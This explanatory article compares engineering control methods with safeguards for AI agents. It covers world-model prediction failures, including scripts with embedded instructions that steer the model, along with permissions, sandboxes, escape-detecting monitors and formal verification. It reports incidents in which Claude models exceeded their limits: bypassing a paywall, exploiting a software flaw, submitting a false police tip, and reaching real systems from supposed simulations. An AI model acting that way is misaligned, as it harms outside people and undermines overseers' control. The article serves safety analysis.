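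The arrangement is similar to the Simplex architecture, but SPOWL has no proven recovery region. It chooses between the two actions using estimates from networks trained together with the world model. Wang and colleagues warn that shared data and representations can make several parts of such a system fail together. SPOWL's safety objective limits the expected total cost, so individual violations remain possible.

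SPOWL violated safety constraints while it was learning to satisfy them. On the easier course, its average cost during training was 0.0133 per step, or about 66,000 over 5 million steps. Violations do no harm in a simulator, but Latyshev and colleagues name those early in training as a limitation for real robots.

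## Can they protect agents that act on computers?

A software agent is a language model that carries out tasks by running commands, editing files and using websites. Its developers can restrict, check and stop it, much as engineers do with a reactor. But they can rarely bound how far an action's effect may differ from the predicted one, so they depend more on safeguards that work without predictions.

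| | Small reactor | Agent on a computer |
|---|---|---|
| Plant | Vessel, heater and feed | The computer, and every website, program and person the agent can reach |
| Input | Heating | A command, a click or a message |
| Measurement | Temperature | Text on the screen, error codes, logs |
| Disturbance | A warmer feed | Software updates, other users, busy servers |
| Limit | x ≤ 10 | Rules such as "change nothing outside this folder" |
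| Safe state | Heating off, vessel cooling | No further actions, though the effects of earlier ones remain |

A heater that is slightly too strong makes a reactor slightly too warm, but a small error in a computer command can have a large effect, because one missing character can change which folder the command deletes. Feedback also helps less when an action can't be undone. The bias update uses the next move to correct the last error, but no later command can restore a file that nobody copied or make somebody forget a message.

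The plant also contains people and programs that react on their own. If an agent publishes a faulty software package, for example, other companies' computers may install it automatically before anyone notices. Some harms also have no sensor to measure them. A log can show that an agent sent a message, but not whether the message was false or whom it hurt.

### Predicting what a command will do

A text-based world model is a language model trained on records of actions and their results. It receives the session's commands and outputs so far and one proposed command, then predicts the text that the computer would return. The agent uses the prediction to decide whether to run the command. To check a longer plan, the agent adds the predicted output to the history and has the model predict the next command's output, so an early mistake can affect every later prediction. Qwen-AgentWorld, from June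 2026, covers seven kinds of environment, including terminals (windows for typing commands) and graphical interfaces.

*False Prophets* (Imgrund, Wimbauer and colleagues, 2026) warns that an agent may run a harmful command because the world model predicted a harmless result. In the paper's example, a script is meant to delete temporary files. The world model assumes a setting that many machines have, and predicts that the script will work. On a machine without it, the script deletes part of the operating system.

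They tested two world models on 700 short terminal scripts, 100 for each of seven kinds of difficulty. A free language model wrote the scripts. The researchers ran each one for up to 30 seconds in an isolated Linux environment and compared the result with the predictions. The table gives the share of outputs that each model predicted exactly:

| Kind of difficulty | Why prediction is hard | Qwen-AgentWorld | Meta's Code World Model |
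|---|---|---|---|
| Long calculations | The run time is unknown | 48% | 31% |
| Chance | The result can differ from run to run | 31% | 9% |
| Missing knowledge | Software versions differ | 41% | 9% |
| Outside conditions | The result depends on clocks, networks or devices | 5% | 11% |
| Very long output | Language models lose count | 25% | 16% |
| Misleading code | It resembles a familiar routine but behaves differently | 91% | 31% |
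| Embedded instructions | Text in the script tries to steer the model | 96% | 55% |

Imgrund and colleagues expect that better models could fix the errors with long output, misleading code and embedded instructions. They consider the other four kinds of error fundamental. For example, no program can determine for every other program whether it will finish.

Their headline figure, failure in up to 95% of cases, matches Qwen-AgentWorld's result on scripts that depend on outside conditions. Some of these failures may be harmless, such as getting the time of day wrong, so the figure isn't the share of attacks that would do damage. The researchers published no attack on a complete agent and knew of no publicly available agent system that relied on such a world model.

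Predicting whether a script will succeed is easier. A program's exit code shows whether it succeeded, and Qwen-AgentWorld predicted this code correctly for 91% of the 700 scripts, compared with 77% for Code World Model. Always predicting success would have scored 87%, because 612 of the scripts ended without an error. Qwen-AgentWorld predicted the exit code correctly for fewer than half of the 88 scripts that failed or ran out of time or memory. In a further test with a one-hour limit, both models underestimated the run time in 95% of cases, which would make a safety check too optimistic.

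Imgrund and colleagues propose five countermeasures:

- Developers can give the world model more facts about the real machine, such as its operating system, processor and current load.
- They can train it on deliberately misleading examples.
- The agent can look up the date or draw a random number in advance, and use the same value in both the prediction and the real command.
- It can ask for several predictions and compare them. Disagreement can reveal that the result depends on chance, but all the predictions may also be wrong in the same way.
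- Developers can limit run time, memory and the length of outputs.

The first measure resembles a plant test because it replaces an assumption about the plant with a measurement. The limits on time and memory do not depend on accurate predictions. Imgrund and colleagues recommend treating both the agent and its world model as untrusted and placing controls around them.

### Small steps that somebody can undo

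Suppose an agent must rename 10,000 files using a rule that is wrong for 3% of them. If it first renames 100 files chosen at random, someone checking them has a 95% chance of finding at least one error. Only about three files will have wrong names by then, and a list of the old names is enough to restore them. This is like a controller making only a fraction of each calculated move.

The method works less well for rare errors. If the rule is wrong for one file in 10,000, checking the first 100 will catch the error only 1% of the time. The method also fails when the smallest step does all the damage. An agent can save old versions of a document, but it can't send part of an email to see how the reader reacts. For such actions, developers can have the agent prepare a draft and let a person send it.

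### Permissions, and a case in which they had gaps

A permission limit works like the limit on the reactor's heating. If an agent's account can only read a database, the agent can't use that account to delete anything, whatever a world model predicts. A written instruction is weaker, because the agent may misread or disregard it. Either way, somebody has to think of the right limit first.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes what Claude, its AI model, did where limits were missing or weak. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, bypassed a restriction to get data that required a token or a fee, and evaded limits in its tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal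 real-world impact.

Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip through a form on a page about an unsolved homicide, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). The model had been told to invent and perform example tasks on random web pages. Its instructions forbade logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but they didn't rule out forms. The police system marked the tip as spam and nobody investigated it, though the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". A program that checks only whether the form went through can't distinguish a true tip from an invented one.

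In another case, the agent could get past the barrier by itself. Kanchwala reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Paywall To Pull Georgia Vote-Count Data Without Authorisation* that Claude requested a token to query a dashboard whose data normally costs money. Claude accessed only aggregate vote counts, and Anthropic has since added safeguards against similar actions.

Anthropic also turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. This resembles keeping a plant closed until technicians have repaired its automatic shutdown system. The restriction works without predicting what Claude would do online, but evaluators learn less about how the model behaves on live websites.

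### Trial runs in a copy

An agent can try a command in a virtual machine, a software copy of a computer. The command actually runs there, so the trial avoids many of the errors of a world model. But the copy must have the same software and settings as the real machine, and it doesn't include the customers who would receive an email or the websites that would respond to a request.

The copy must also be separate from the real world. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organisations' systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet, so actions that would have been harmless in a simulation reached real targets.

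The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately left internet access on when it tested the hacking skills of another model, Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. AISI no longer includes internet access in its cyber tests by default. In both sets of tests, the models ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic adds to its released models, so the results don't show how often this would happen in ordinary use.

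### Checking and stopping

Wang and colleagues write that a checking model gives more valuable evidence if it is independent of the system it evaluates and covers the conditions that system will meet. A world model built from the same language model as the agent may share the agent's false assumptions and miss the resulting errors.

Anthropic has added a check that doesn't have to predict the damage an action would do. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that looks for attempts to probe or escape a test environment, and for unexpected internet access. When it detects either, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. The classifier can still miss an attempt, so permission limits are still needed.

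Reviewing records afterwards can miss incidents too. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts but overlooked a set of tests with internet access, which included one of the four incidents. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan picked out. This search found all four incidents again and no others as severe. A process engineer would be unlikely to count Claude's review of its own actions as an independent layer.

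Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI has tools designed to alert safety teams within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and to pause the model automatically if the teams can't resolve the alert in that time. An agent that runs one command every ten seconds can run 180 in half an hour. To stop a single irreversible command, a trip would have to act before the command runs.

Stopping also leaves work unfinished. If an agent stops after moving half of a company's records to a new database, neither database is complete. Developers can avoid this by having the agent copy everything first, check the copy and then switch to the new database in one step. The agent then has a safe state at almost every moment, as the reactor does because it cools by itself.

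### Guaranteed safe AI

In *Towards guaranteed safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues propose a three-part framework for proving in advance that an AI system's actions are acceptable. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world. A specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

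The proof for tube MPC already has this form. The reactor's equation and the error bound |w| ≤ 1 are the world model, x ≤ 10 and |u| ≤ 5 are the specification, and recursive feasibility is part of the proof. Dalrymple and colleagues want to extend such guarantees to much more capable systems and much larger parts of the world.

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set up its Safeguarded AI programme to pursue this idea. Dalrymple led it at first. The original plan was to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would use world models and proofs to reduce the risks from other AI agents. The goal was to provide quantitative guarantees like those people expect of nuclear power and passenger aviation.

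The programme has since narrowed its first goals, under a plan that its director, Ammann, set out in *Safeguarded AI* in May 2026. ARIA cancelled the machine-learning part and moved its £18 million to tools that help AI agents write and check formal proofs. Ammann explains that AI had advanced faster than expected and that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The first applications are in cybersecurity, with energy grids, transport and other physical systems to follow as the tools mature. At the time of the plan, the tooling work was fully funded, some money for applications was still unallocated, and the programme was due to end in late 2027.

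AI could make the proofs much easier to produce. A proof can be easy to check even if it is hard to find. For example, engineers have to work out how wide the reactor's tube should be, but anyone can then confirm the answer with one line of arithmetic. ARIA therefore wants untrusted AI systems to search for proofs and a small, trusted program to check them.

### Is the world model the weak link?

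Critics object that a correct proof about a wrong model guarantees nothing about the world. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that the most worrying threats from AI are too complex to model in enough detail. Delgrange, who supports combining learning with verification, notes that existing methods need an accurate explicit model, need fully known dynamics, or don't scale to large problems. Proving that an email will do no harm, for example, would require a model of everyone who might read it.

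Proponents reply that the model doesn't have to be exact. Ammann wants formal models to include uncertainty, even where nobody can assign a probability. The reactor's error bound already works this way. But the bound has a drawback here too, because if the model allows for any possible reaction to an email, the verifier can't approve sending any email.

Ammann also proposes checking during operation whether observations still match the model. In some applications, a monitor and a backup controller would work alongside the main controller, as in the Simplex architecture. This can limit the damage if the first sign of an error is small and the backup still has time to act. It doesn't help if the first harmful action is irreversible or if nobody measures the harm. Delgrange suggests continually updating the estimate of the model's error and having the verifier mark poorly known situations as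 uncertified. The agent could then avoid them or collect more data.

The proponents' case is strongest for software, because its behaviour follows from code that a verifier can read. Ammann cites a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA in which formally verified components, such as the seL4 operating-system kernel, withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a helicopter. Formal verification can rule out whole classes of programming errors if the hardware behaves as the proof assumes. It could make the software that confines an agent much harder to break, but it wouldn't stop an agent with permission to submit forms from sending the police a false tip.
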